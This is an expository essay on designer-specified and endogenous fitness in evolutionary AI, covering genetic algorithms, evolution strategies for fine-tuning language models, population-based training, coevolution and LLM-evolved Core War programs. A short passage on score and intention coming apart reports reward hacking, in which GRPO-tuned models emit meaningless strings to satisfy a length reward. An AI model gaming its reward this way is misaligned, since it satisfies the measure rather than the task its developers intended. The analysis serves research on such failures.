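# Designer-specified and endogenous fitness in evolutionary AI methods

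## What fitness means and who sets it

Evolutionary methods in artificial intelligence work on a population of variants, which may be strings of numbers, computer programs, neural networks or robot controllers. They copy some variants more than others, make small changes to the copies, and repeat this over many generations. In the genetic algorithm, the best-known of these methods, the designer writes a test or formula that gives every variant a score, which determines how many copies it receives. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike systems in software and other media, have also built systems with no such score. In these systems, variants spread through a simulated world by finding resources, surviving and reproducing.

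The score in a genetic algorithm is designer-specified fitness, and variants selected by it tend to get better at whatever the designer chose to measure. Fitness is endogenous when reproductive success comes only from what variants do in their environment. Those variants tend to get better at leaving copies, sometimes by means that the designer did not foresee and may not want.

### The conditions for selection

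In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions under which a population evolves by selection. Individuals must differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Those differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential reproduction). Parents that contribute more than others to future generations must tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection.

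The conditions are deliberately general. Inheritance can run through genes, other parts of the cell or culture, as long as the correlation between parent and offspring holds. Some individuals can out-reproduce others for any reason, even without a struggle over scarce food. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more nutrient broth than they can use. Selection still occurs if one strain divides faster, because its share of the population grows.

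Dog breeding meets the conditions just as bacteria in a flask do. Dogs differ in temper, puppies partly inherit their parents' temper, and a breeder lets the calm ones mate. A genetic algorithm also meets them. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that the conditions hold even when intelligent designers set every criterion of selection. So if a population of programs meets the conditions, we can infer that it will evolve, but we learn almost nothing about who or what is directing its evolution.

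In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin discussed three kinds of selection in turn. In methodical selection, people deliberately breed for a trait they want, as when breeders of companion dogs select for obedience and keep aggressive animals from reproducing. In unconscious selection, people favour certain animals or plants without meaning to alter the breed. For example, a farmer who keeps the best laying hens through the winter and eats the others still changes the flock. In natural selection, nobody chooses. Darwin wrote of a plant at the edge of a desert struggling against the drought, and where such plants differ, those that lose less water will tend to leave more seed.

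Domestication is a matter of degree. Biologists most often define it by control of reproduction, and by that criterion, Boudry and Friederich note, house cats are at best half domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. They consider it a verbal question whether breeding is a kind of natural selection, but who controls reproduction matters because it affects which traits we should expect. Wild animals mostly look after their own survival, while many dogs are meek because people bred meek dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction for AI between a breeder scenario, in which humans control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment.

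### A score that causes copying and a count that records it

The word "fitness" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the basic genetic algorithm as a loop that starts with a random population. Each pass calculates the fitness of every member, uses those values to select parents, and produces a new population from them by recombination and mutation. Fitness here exists before reproduction and causes it. In biology, reproduction comes first, and an organism's fitness is the number, or expected number, of descendants it leaves.

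Mitchell and Forrest distinguish "exogenous" from "endogenous" fitness. Their example of endogenous fitness is a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which agents move about a grid with food and predators on it. An agent dies if its internal energy store runs too low or a predator catches it. Once the store is full enough, the agent can reproduce, either by cloning its genome or by recombining it with a neighbour's. An agent's fitness results from everything that happens to it over its life, and no part of the program scores its genome.

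A researcher can still calculate a fitness value in such a system and simply not use it. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv, in *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, did this with programs that copy themselves. Their "observational fitness" is

f = m / γ

where γ is the number of processor cycles a program needs to copy itself, and m, its merit, is the number of instructions in its genome that it actually executes, sometimes multiplied by a bonus for completing calculations. In the simpler of their two set-ups there were no bonuses and every program received the same allowance of processor time. One handwritten ancestor took 857 cycles to copy itself. Its evolved descendants took on average 498 for the first offspring and 414 for the second. Faster copiers left more copies, and the formula only kept track. Delete it from the software and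 the same programs would spread; delete the fitness function from a genetic algorithm and nothing remains to decide who becomes a parent.

Norman Packard called the two arrangements extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation, in work that later writers date to 1988 or 1989. *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (Channon and Damper, 1999) quotes his definitions. Adaptation is extrinsic when a specified fitness function governs evolution, and intrinsic when evolution happens "automatically" from the dynamics of a system with many interacting and evolving parts. *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) studies an intrinsic model. Its agents live on a plane where a resource regrows at intervals, and whether they survive and reproduce depends on how well they find the resource and on their metabolism.

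Channon and Damper equate extrinsic adaptation with artificial selection and intrinsic adaptation with natural selection. This works well enough for computer systems, but the two pairs of terms do not quite match. The farmer with the hens is choosing, so the selection is artificial, but no one has specified a fitness function.

### Three forms of fitness

Let x be a variant, P the population it belongs to (which variants are present and how many of each), and E the environment, including its resources, hazards and rules.

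The simplest form is **f(x)**, a score that depends on the variant alone. Hinton and Nowlan's model of learning and evolution, which Mitchell and Forrest describe, uses such a score. Each variant is a string of 20 settings, some fixed and some learnable. It gets 1,000 random guesses at the learnable ones, and the sooner it finds the single correct combination, the higher it scores. Apart from luck in guessing, a string's score doesn't depend on the other strings.

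The second form is **f(x, P)**, a score that also depends on the population. Suppose the score is wins minus losses per game of rock-paper-scissors against opponents from the population. If 60% of opponents play scissors, 30% rock and 10% paper, a variant that always plays rock scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If 60% play paper and 10% scissors instead, the same variant scores −0.5, even though the designer's rule for winning is the same. This is called frequency-dependent fitness. When the opponents also evolve, each side keeps changing the other's score.

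The third form, **w(x, P, E)**, is the number of descendants that a variant can expect to leave in population P and environment E. It is an expectation because the actual number also depends on luck, as when lightning strikes a well-adapted plant. An example in Lewontin shows how fitness depends on E. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues grew RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them, and obtained a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor of copying. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so in eight minutes one mutant molecule would become 16 and one original about 4. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

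The other case is a mould, *Neurospora*, in which many nuclei can share one cell body. A nucleus with a mutation that stops it making adenine ordinarily cannot replicate unless adenine comes from outside. But if nuclei with two different defects of this sort share a colony, each kind supplies the enzyme the other lacks, and both replicate. Here w depends on the other nuclei in the colony as well as on the medium. Lewontin thought that selection of organisms often depends on the make-up of the population, and might even usually do so.

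In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor sorts artificial evolutionary systems into three groups. Systems in the first group have an external fitness function, which is usually fixed. In the second, coevolving organisms compete in a game that the designer specified. In the third, individuals compete for limited resources such as memory or processor time, with no higher goal. An individual's success in this last group depends on which others are alive, so it changes as others are born and die.

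Every system that makes copies has a w, including those with a score. In a genetic algorithm that keeps the population at a constant size and hands out copies in proportion to score, a variant's expected number of copies is its own score divided by the average score:

w = f(x) / (average f in P)

So w depends on the population even when f does not. A variant that scores 90 has 1.35 expected copies when the average score is 66.7, but exactly one when every rival also scores 90. The variants still rank in the same order by expected copies as by score.

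If copying does not depend on score, the programs' ranking by number of copies can be the reverse of their ranking by score. For example, three programs, A, B and C, might solve 90, 70 and 40 puzzles out of 100. Solving more puzzles takes more code, and longer programs take longer to copy, so A needs 60 processor cycles to make one copy of itself, B needs 30 and C needs 20. The population starts with equal numbers of each, and copying is exact. In the first case, a genetic algorithm copies programs in proportion to the puzzles they solve. In the second, puzzle scores have no effect on copying. Each program has 120 cycles to copy itself before the system deletes it, and there is room for all the offspring.

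| Program | Score f(x) | Share after three generations, copying by score | Offspring w when programs copy themselves | Share after three generations, self-copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 64% | 2 | 3% |
| B | 70 | 30% | 4 | 22% |
| C | 40 | 6% | 6 | 75% |

Program A has the highest puzzle score but the fewest descendants. An experimenter who ran the second world and kept reporting average puzzle scores would see them fall each generation, even as the population became steadily fitter in the biological sense.

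### Five questions for every case

Actual systems are often harder to classify than these toy worlds. Channon and Damper discuss one that Sannier and Goodman built in 1987. Individuals wander over a grid with food in two separate areas, called farms. Each individual has a strength, which rises when the individual eats and falls with every time step. An individual reproduces when its strength is above one threshold and dies when it is below another. The farms have opposite seasons, and a farm yields less after individuals have overgrazed or neglected it. Two ways of life evolved that nobody had specified: farmers, who stayed put, and nomads, who circled the world to pass through each farm in its summer. Farmers could live without nomads, but nomads died out without farmers to keep the farms in use.

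Is strength a designer's score or an organism's energy store? It has something of both, and a single label hides that. Five narrower questions do better:

1. Who scores the variants, if anyone does?
2. Who makes the copies?
3. Who removes variants?
4. Where do the resources come from?
5. Can heritable traits change any of these?

No one ranks individual farmers and nomads by a desired behaviour, but the designers set the thresholds. The simulation copies individuals and removes the dead. The designers supply food on a schedule that responds to grazing, so heritable movement rules can change the food supply for the lineage that carries them and for others. No mutation can change a threshold or let individuals copy themselves.

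Whether a score selects the parents is a separate question from whether the agents copy themselves. Thomas Ray, a biologist who turned to digital evolution, argued that without self-replication the simulator has to fix the mechanism of selection in advance (quoted in Taylor 1999, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*). Ackley and Littman's agents are a partial counterexample. Their genomes hold only the settings of two neural networks, so the simulation has to do the copying, yet no score selects the parents. Ray's argument does apply to the energy required for reproduction, which the designers fixed and no agent can change.

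Removal is a separate question because computer memory is finite. The bacteria in surplus broth show that selection does not require scarcity, but a growing population of programs soon fills the memory. The rule for removing programs then helps determine which ones leave descendants.

None of the five answers removes the designer's influence, because somebody has to write each simulation's rules, such as what counts as food, how far an agent can see and what an instruction does. *The Ecology of Echo* (Hraber, Jones and Forrest, 1997) describes reproduction in Echo as endogenous because agents must gather resources from their surroundings, or from one another by trade and combat, but the model still specifies the grid of sites where they do this. When parasites evolved in Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, Taylor found them a little less surprising given how Ray had designed the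 language's jump instructions. Endogenous fitness means that the rules include no score for selecting parents. The designer can still shape the rules in other ways, and can encourage a behaviour to some extent by rewarding it with food or processor time.

Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv objected that in earlier systems of self-copying programs a human had designed the language once and for all, so they put the description of each program's processor and instruction set into its own genome, where mutation could change it. The definitions of individual instructions changed a good deal, especially when programs could earn extra time by doing calculations. The processor changed little, and at least 90% of the population always kept its original structure. The evolvable instructions still had to be assembled from a set of basic ones that the two researchers had written themselves.

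## Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and population-based training

The methods at the designer-specified end of the range all use a score set by the designer, but in different ways. A genetic algorithm allocates copies according to this score. An evolution strategy uses many scores to determine which way to move a single parent. Population-based training, a method for neural networks, uses scores to select which partly trained networks to overwrite.

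### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Suppose the variants are strings of eight binary digits, and the designer scores each string by counting its 1s. The first generation is four random strings with a total score of 12. Under fitness-proportional selection, a string's chance of becoming a parent at each draw is its score divided by 12.

| String | Score | Chance per draw | Expected copies in four draws |
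|---|---|---|---|
| A: 11101110 | 6 | 50% | 2.00 |
| B: 10010010 | 3 | 25% | 1.00 |
| C: 01000001 | 2 | 17% | 0.67 |
| D: 00001000 | 1 | 8% | 0.33 |

The program draws four times, as if spinning a roulette wheel on which A takes up half the rim. Suppose it draws A, B, A and C. D then leaves no offspring, which will happen in about 71% of such generations. Even A, the fittest, had a one-in-sixteen chance of leaving none.

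Next comes recombination, in which the program pairs the first A with B, cuts both after the fourth digit and swaps the ends, giving 11100010 and 10011110. It cuts the second A and C after the sixth digit and gets 11101101 and 01000010. Mutation then flips each digit with a small probability. Here it flips only the fourth digit of the third string, making 11111101. The four offspring replace the four parents. The average score rises from 3 to 4.5 and the best from 6 to 7.

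The designer's score is used only to draw the parents. The cuts and the mutation don't depend on it, and most of the gain came before them, because the parents drawn already averaged 4.25. If the designer had counted 0s in the same strings instead, D would have scored 7 out of a total of 20, giving it an expected 1.4 copies, and A's expected number of copies would have dropped from 2 to 0.4.

Real scores are rarely this transparent. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) suggest scoring a legged robot by how far it walks before it falls.

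### Evolution strategies: many samples, one parent

An evolution strategy starts from one list of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The program makes N altered copies θ + σε, where ε is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ sets its size, and scores each copy with the designer's function f. The strategy tries to raise the average score of the whole cloud of copies around θ:

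J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

The direction in which this average rises fastest is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[f(θ + σε) · ε]

To see why, write J as a sum over all variants x, with each score weighted by the probability of drawing x. Moving θ changes only the probabilities. For a normal distribution centred on θ, the derivative of the log-probability of x with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Multiplying this by the score and averaging gives the formula. It contains no derivative of f, so f can be a pass-or-fail test or a program whose output changes abruptly. In practice, the algorithm estimates the expectation by averaging over its N samples, then moves θ a small step in the direction of this estimate.

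An example with two parameters, a and b, shows how odd this is as a kind of evolution. Suppose the score is a − 10b² and the parent is at (0, 0), where it scores 0. Take σ = 1 and, for simplicity, let the noise in each parameter be +1 or −1. The copies (1, 1) and (1, −1) score −9, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) score −11, so all four are worse than the parent. But multiplying each copy's score by its noise in a parameter and averaging over the copies gives (−9 − 9 + 11 + 11)/4 = 1 for a, and 0 for b. A step of 0.1 along a moves the parent to (0.1, 0), where it scores 0.1. A genetic algorithm that had to pick its next parents from those four copies would start the next generation with parents scoring at most −9.

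*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in large language models, too, every altered copy can score consistently below the parent while the parent keeps improving. The result held across models, tasks and modalities. The paper's explanation is that a random change in such a high-dimensional space makes the model worse, but the scores still carry information about good directions, which the averaging recovers.

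"Population" is therefore a misleading word for the N copies, which are samples taken around one parent and have no descendants of their own. Once the program has their scores, it discards them all and generates the next N copies from the updated θ. The program often rescales the scores to average zero, in which case a below-average copy also shapes the next parent by pushing θ away from that copy's noise.

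Evolution strategies are often introduced roughly as recombination, with an update in which every sample is a parent weighted by its score. Even on that description, all the lines of descent merge at every step, so no line can spread at another's expense, and a parent with a negative weight has no obvious counterpart in biology. Lewontin's heredity condition compares parents that contribute more with parents that contribute less, which requires more than one line of descent. This argument applies to the single-parent form that recent AI work uses, but not to some older evolution strategies, which keep several parents and select among their offspring.

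*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a model with d parameters, the update converges to the gradient of the fitness function f itself if the mutation size σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as d grows. The proof assumes that f is smooth near the parent and does not grow too fast elsewhere. In that limit, the strategy finds by trial the same uphill direction that ordinary gradient ascent would follow.

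### Fine-tuning language models this way

Developers usually fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which samples many answers from a model and makes the rewarded ones more likely. An evolution strategy adds noise to the model's weights instead. Most researchers assumed this would not work with billions of weights, since earlier experiments had used populations of 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million weights.

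In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of 30. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, giving each method the same number of training evaluations. Each copy in the population always gave its most likely answer, so differences in score came from the weights and not from chance in the wording.

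The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning on every model. It raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning run. The smallest Qwen model improved from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning reached at most 0.5%. The smallest margin was on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 16.8% against 14.5%. The average gain across the seven models was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model but used one setting throughout for their own method, which makes the comparison more convincing, although it covers only one narrow task.

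The next obstacle was memory, because the noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes nearly 17 million numbers for every copy. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the noise by multiplying two thin matrices, which together hold only 8,192 numbers in the thinnest case. The update can still change the whole matrix freely because it averages over many copies. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than the plain method.

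Sarkar and colleagues used the method to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model predicted text better than a conventionally trained network of the same depth and width (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better), though the largest population needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. In fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. On HMMT, a harder competition, it rose only from 11% to 13%. These models used RWKV, a recurrent architecture that leaves more memory free for evaluating copies than the usual transformer does. On transformers, they report results similar to GRPO's.

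Newer work also suggests rough parity. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies over five models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A plain evolution strategy reached 72.07%, GRPO 73.26%, and the paper's own version, which reweights problems by difficulty and replays selected ones, 73.53%. The large lead on Countdown does not seem to carry over. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) presents a variant of EGGROLL that needs half as many evaluations for each direction of noise. Given equal running time, the variant was significantly better in eleven of fourteen fine-tuning settings and significantly worse in none.

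Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning with evolution strategies makes models lose earlier abilities. Qiu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models stayed closer to the original than those trained with GRPO, and took this as a sign that the models had kept their earlier abilities. The title of a later paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), states the opposite conclusion.

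Researchers still set fitness at these larger scales, because they write the check that scores the answers. A million samples around one parent are no more like a wild population than thirty are.

### Population-based training

Population-based training does have lineages. Training a neural network by gradient descent depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which fixes how large a step each update takes. Good values are hard to guess and may change during training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train a few dozen networks side by side, each with its own settings, and repeat the following loop:

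1. Each network trains for a while by gradient descent.
2. The program evaluates it on the measure that the designer cares about, which may differ from the one that gradient descent improves.
3. In the "exploit" step, a network that does badly gives up its weights and settings and takes those of a better one. In one version, any network in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%.
4. In the "explore" step, the program changes the copied settings, for instance by multiplying each by 1.2 or 0.8, and training resumes.

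Population-based training uses the score at the exploit step, when a weaker network copies a stronger one. Because the copy includes the trained weights, a network passes on what it has learned, which organisms cannot do through their genes. In a toy example from the paper, two workers try to bring two numbers from 0.9 down to zero, but one worker's setting lets it reduce only the first number and the other's only the second. Alone, each ends with a score of about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. If the weaker worker copies the stronger every four steps, it continues from the other's progress, and they reach the optimum.

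On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, population-based training averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search using the same number of networks. Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees of two populations and found that all the final networks in each descended from a single initial network, though some rival branches had lasted a long time. An evolution strategy with one parent lacks this full competition between lineages.

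However, population-based training always compares current scores, so it can discard a setting before its benefits appear. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) makes this criticism, pointing out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Even so, population-based training slightly beat a heavily hand-tuned schedule for English–German translation in the 2017 experiments.

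### Rewards that evolve inside the agents

The same method can also change what an agent learns to pursue. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents trained only on the final result learned nothing, because a single win or loss after thousands of actions gives them very little to learn from.

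Each agent therefore carried an internal reward, a table with one number for each of 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to collect as much of this reward as it could. Periodically, the program picked another agent and used past matches to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. If the estimate was below a threshold, which the preprint gives as 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's network, reward table and hyperparameters. The program then raised or lowered each copied value by 20% with a probability of 5%.

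Early on, the evolved reward tables gave agents a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents with hand-tuned rewards levelled off below strong human players, but agents with evolved rewards surpassed those players.

Fitness remains external to the agents, because copying depends on winning matches, while the internal reward steers learning. Agents inherit their reward tables, and no designer wrote the final numbers. An agent whose table gave ten times as much reward for every event would collect ten times the reward but leave no extra copies unless it also won more matches. Winning depends on the rest of the population, so the score has the form f(x, P), but the designers chose that score and the list of 13 events.

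Ackley and Littman's grid-world agents each inherited two networks. One rated how good a situation was, and the agent learned from those ratings, much as the game players learned from their tables. The agents reproduced when they had stored enough energy, whereas the game players reproduced only when the program copied them after comparing match results. An agent can have an evolved goal under either method of reproduction.

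| Question | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores the variants? | The designer's function | The designer's function | The designer's measure, or match results under the designer's rules |
| Who makes the copies? | The program, in proportion to score | The program, always from one parent | The program, from better networks |
| Who removes variants? | The program replaces the whole generation | The program discards every sample | The program overwrites weaker networks |
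| Where do resources come from? | A fixed number of places | A fixed number of evaluations | A fixed number of training runs |
| Can heritable traits change any of these? | No | No | No, though they can change how and what an agent learns |

### When the score and the intention come apart

A fixed score lets the designer control selection, but selection follows the score as written, not what the designer meant by it. Lehman and colleagues write that designers usually choose a simple measure that seems to capture the qualities of a good solution. Problems arise when an unintended kind of variant scores as well or better.

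Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. Asked to name a primary colour, the model should say "Red", but any three characters would have earned the same reward. Under GRPO, with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, some runs produced strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy reached comparable rewards without any penalty and did not produce such strings.

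Their proposed explanation is that the strategy maximises J(θ), the average score of many models with similar weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights raises the average very little. This is plausible, but they had not tested it directly, and the evidence comes from one model on one task with four runs per setting. Averaging would not protect against a trick that all the neighbouring models share.

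In the 1990s, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over land. Some evolved tall bodies and gained their speed by toppling over. A small change to a tall body nearly always leaves it tall, so the altered creature topples too.

The toppling creatures were a product of artificial selection, not natural selection. Nobody wanted them, but Sims had chosen the rule that produced them. Falling over did nothing to help a creature feed, survive or reproduce. It led to more copies only because a program measured speed and copied whatever scored well. The criterion was badly chosen, as when breeders select dogs for flat faces and get dogs that struggle to breathe. Sims could also remove the advantage without changing the creatures. He let each body settle on the ground before the measurement began, so falling no longer raised its score.

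## Sorting networks and their test cases: fitness that depends on rivals

Sims had to notice the toppling creatures himself before he could change the test. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis let the tests evolve as well, so that they would keep exposing flaws without his help. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), he bred sorting networks in one population and test cases in another, and scored the members of each by how they fared against the other. Some researchers see this dependence on rivals as a step away from designer-specified fitness.

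### How Hillis evolved the tests

A sorting network sorts a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of steps. Each step, called a comparator, compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A network can sort any three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparator, it still sorts most lists but turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3.

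Networks are easy to check because one that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. For three positions there are eight such lists, and the shortened network fails only on 1, 1, 0. For sixteen positions, the size Hillis studied, there are 65,536.

The aim was to sort sixteen numbers with as few comparators as possible. In 1962, Bose and Nelson found a method that needed 65 and conjectured that this was the minimum. Other researchers reduced the number to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969, Green found a network with 60, which was still the best known when Hillis wrote.

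Hillis first ran a genetic algorithm on a population of 65,536 networks without evolving the tests. Each genome had 60 sites, with two versions of the comparator at each site. The network got one comparator if the versions matched and both if they differed, so it had between 60 and 120 comparators in total. He started every genome with the 32 comparators that open most of the best known networks and filled in the rest at random. A network's score was the percentage of a random sample of lists that it sorted correctly, and only the better half of the population bred. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparators, the same number as in 1962.

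The networks became short, although the score did not reward this, because a parent passed on only one version of each site. Long networks had two different comparators at many sites, so their offspring often lacked one that they needed.

Hillis saw two problems. Populations settled on good but flawed networks that almost any small change made worse. After a few generations, nearly every network also passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

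He then added the second population, made up of what he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and shared a place on a grid with one network. The network was scored on those lists, and the parasite earned a point for each list the network failed to sort. Both populations evolved through selection, recombination and mutation. The best network now had 61 comparators, four fewer than before and one more than Green's.

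The three-position case shows how the parasites help. Suppose network A compares positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3, while network B makes the same comparisons in the opposite order. A fails only on 1, 1, 0 and B only on 1, 0, 0, so each sorts seven of the eight lists. If almost every network is of type A, parasites that contain 1, 1, 0 spread, and A's score falls while B still passes. Once B is common, parasites with 1, 0, 0 do better and B loses its advantage. Hillis described this as a "frequency selective fitness function", which selects against a flawed strategy when many networks share it. No parasite can score against a network that sorts every list.

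Hillis reported that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gave only the best network from each method, not the spread between runs. He had also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he described only the coevolving version because its results were the most interesting. So we can't tell how much of the improvement required evolving the tests rather than just varying them. The parasites also could not have helped him beat Green's 60-comparator network, because the genome could not encode a smaller one.

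### Hawks and doves

The hawk-dove game is a simple way to calculate frequency-dependent fitness. It comes from evolutionary game theory, which *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* (2014) traces to a paper by Maynard Smith and Price. Animals meet in pairs over a prize worth 2. Hawks fight for it, and the loser of a fight loses 4 through injury. Doves never fight. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize. Two doves share the prize and get 1 each. Two hawks each win half the time, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. An animal's payoff is added to the number of offspring it would have had anyway.

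If p is the share of hawks in the population, the average payoffs are

hawk: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

dove: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

| Share of hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Which type spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 | Hawks |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 90% | −0.7 | 0.1 | Doves |

The payoffs are equal when 2 − 3p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. This equilibrium is stable because hawks do better than doves when they make up less than half the population and worse when they make up more.

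The population's average payoff is 1 − 2p². In a population of doves it is 1, and if a few hawks arrive and spread, it falls to 0.5. The type with the higher payoff increases at every step, yet both types end up with a lower payoff than the doves had at the start. This can't happen when copying follows a fixed score f(x), because selection on its own never lowers the average of a fixed score.

### Success against rivals and success on a fixed test

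When fitness depends on rivals, a variant's score can rise without the variant improving. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied this with three "number games", chosen to be simple enough for an experimenter to follow everything that happens. They distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. Later work, such as *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014), uses the terms subjective and objective fitness for these.

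In the simplest number game, each variant is a number and the larger number wins. Objective fitness is the number itself, and subjective fitness is the share of current rivals it beats. Suppose 35 faces rivals of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and beats three of the four. Many generations later, its descendant 65 faces 50, 60, 70 and 80, and beats two. Subjective fitness has dropped from 75% to 50%, while objective fitness has nearly doubled.

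Subjective fitness can also stop guiding selection, which researchers call disengagement. Against rivals that are all above 80, both 35 and 65 lose every match, so selection cannot favor 65. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addresses this problem by making parasites less virulent, rewarding them most for moderate success against their hosts. This helped in a simple model, and the results suggest that it can also help with sorting networks.

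Hillis could always have measured a network's objective fitness by running it on all 65,536 lists. For many problems, no such test exists or it takes too much computation to run. Coevolution is attractive in those cases because it needs only rivals, but without an objective test it is hard to know whether it is working.

### Payoffs as population growth

In 1991, Kristian Lindgren built a model with no particular problem to solve. Arthur, in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, describes it as a computerised tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, both do quite well, but a player who defects against a cooperator does even better. If both defect, both do badly. A strategy is a set of instructions for choosing the next move based on the latest moves. Every strategy plays every other. Successful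 strategies replicate and unsuccessful ones die out, while the total number of players stays fixed.

In models of this kind, payoffs set the rate of growth:

change in x = d · x · (s − s̄)

Here x is a strategy's share of the population, s is its average payoff, s̄ is the population's average payoff, and d sets how fast shares change. The same rule applies to hawks and doves. When hawks make up 10% of the population, s is 1.7 and s̄ is 0.98, so with d = 0.1 their share rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.72, from 10% to about 10.7%.

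Lindgren let players make occasional mistakes and let mutations lengthen a strategy's memory. Mistakes are one reason memory can be useful. Two players who each copy the other's last move will cooperate indefinitely, but after one mistake they take turns punishing each other. A strategy that remembers more moves can recognise this pattern and return to cooperation. Lindgren's populations began with strategies that remembered a single move, and strategies with longer memories later took over.

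Lindgren did not specify which strategy should win, but the rules he chose still mattered a great deal. In his later *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, he varied the payoffs, the kinds of mistake and the space in which players met. In one version, with a finite number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, but evolution usually avoided that outcome when he added a spatial dimension.

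### Language models that write Core War programs

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs that fight one another. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that organisms must continually evolve just to keep up with others that are also evolving. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which the goal is to be the last program running. They share a simulated computer's memory, typically 8,000 cells, and the computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can crash a rival by placing an instruction where the rival will run it.

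The method starts with one warrior and works in rounds. Each round, it evolves a new warrior to defeat all the earlier winners, which stay fixed. Within a round, the program keeps an archive divided into cells by how many threads a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. It picks a warrior at random from the archive and prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for a modified version that might perform better. After test battles, the new version goes into the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring warrior. The search did markedly worse when Kumar and colleagues put all warriors in a single cell.

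The score rewards survival. In a battle with N warriors and T time steps, the warriors still alive at each step share N/T points equally. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each gets 1 point. If one crashes the other halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points (0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second) and the other gets 0.5.

To test the effect of a fixed opponent, Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. Most had overfitted to the one opponent they evolved against.

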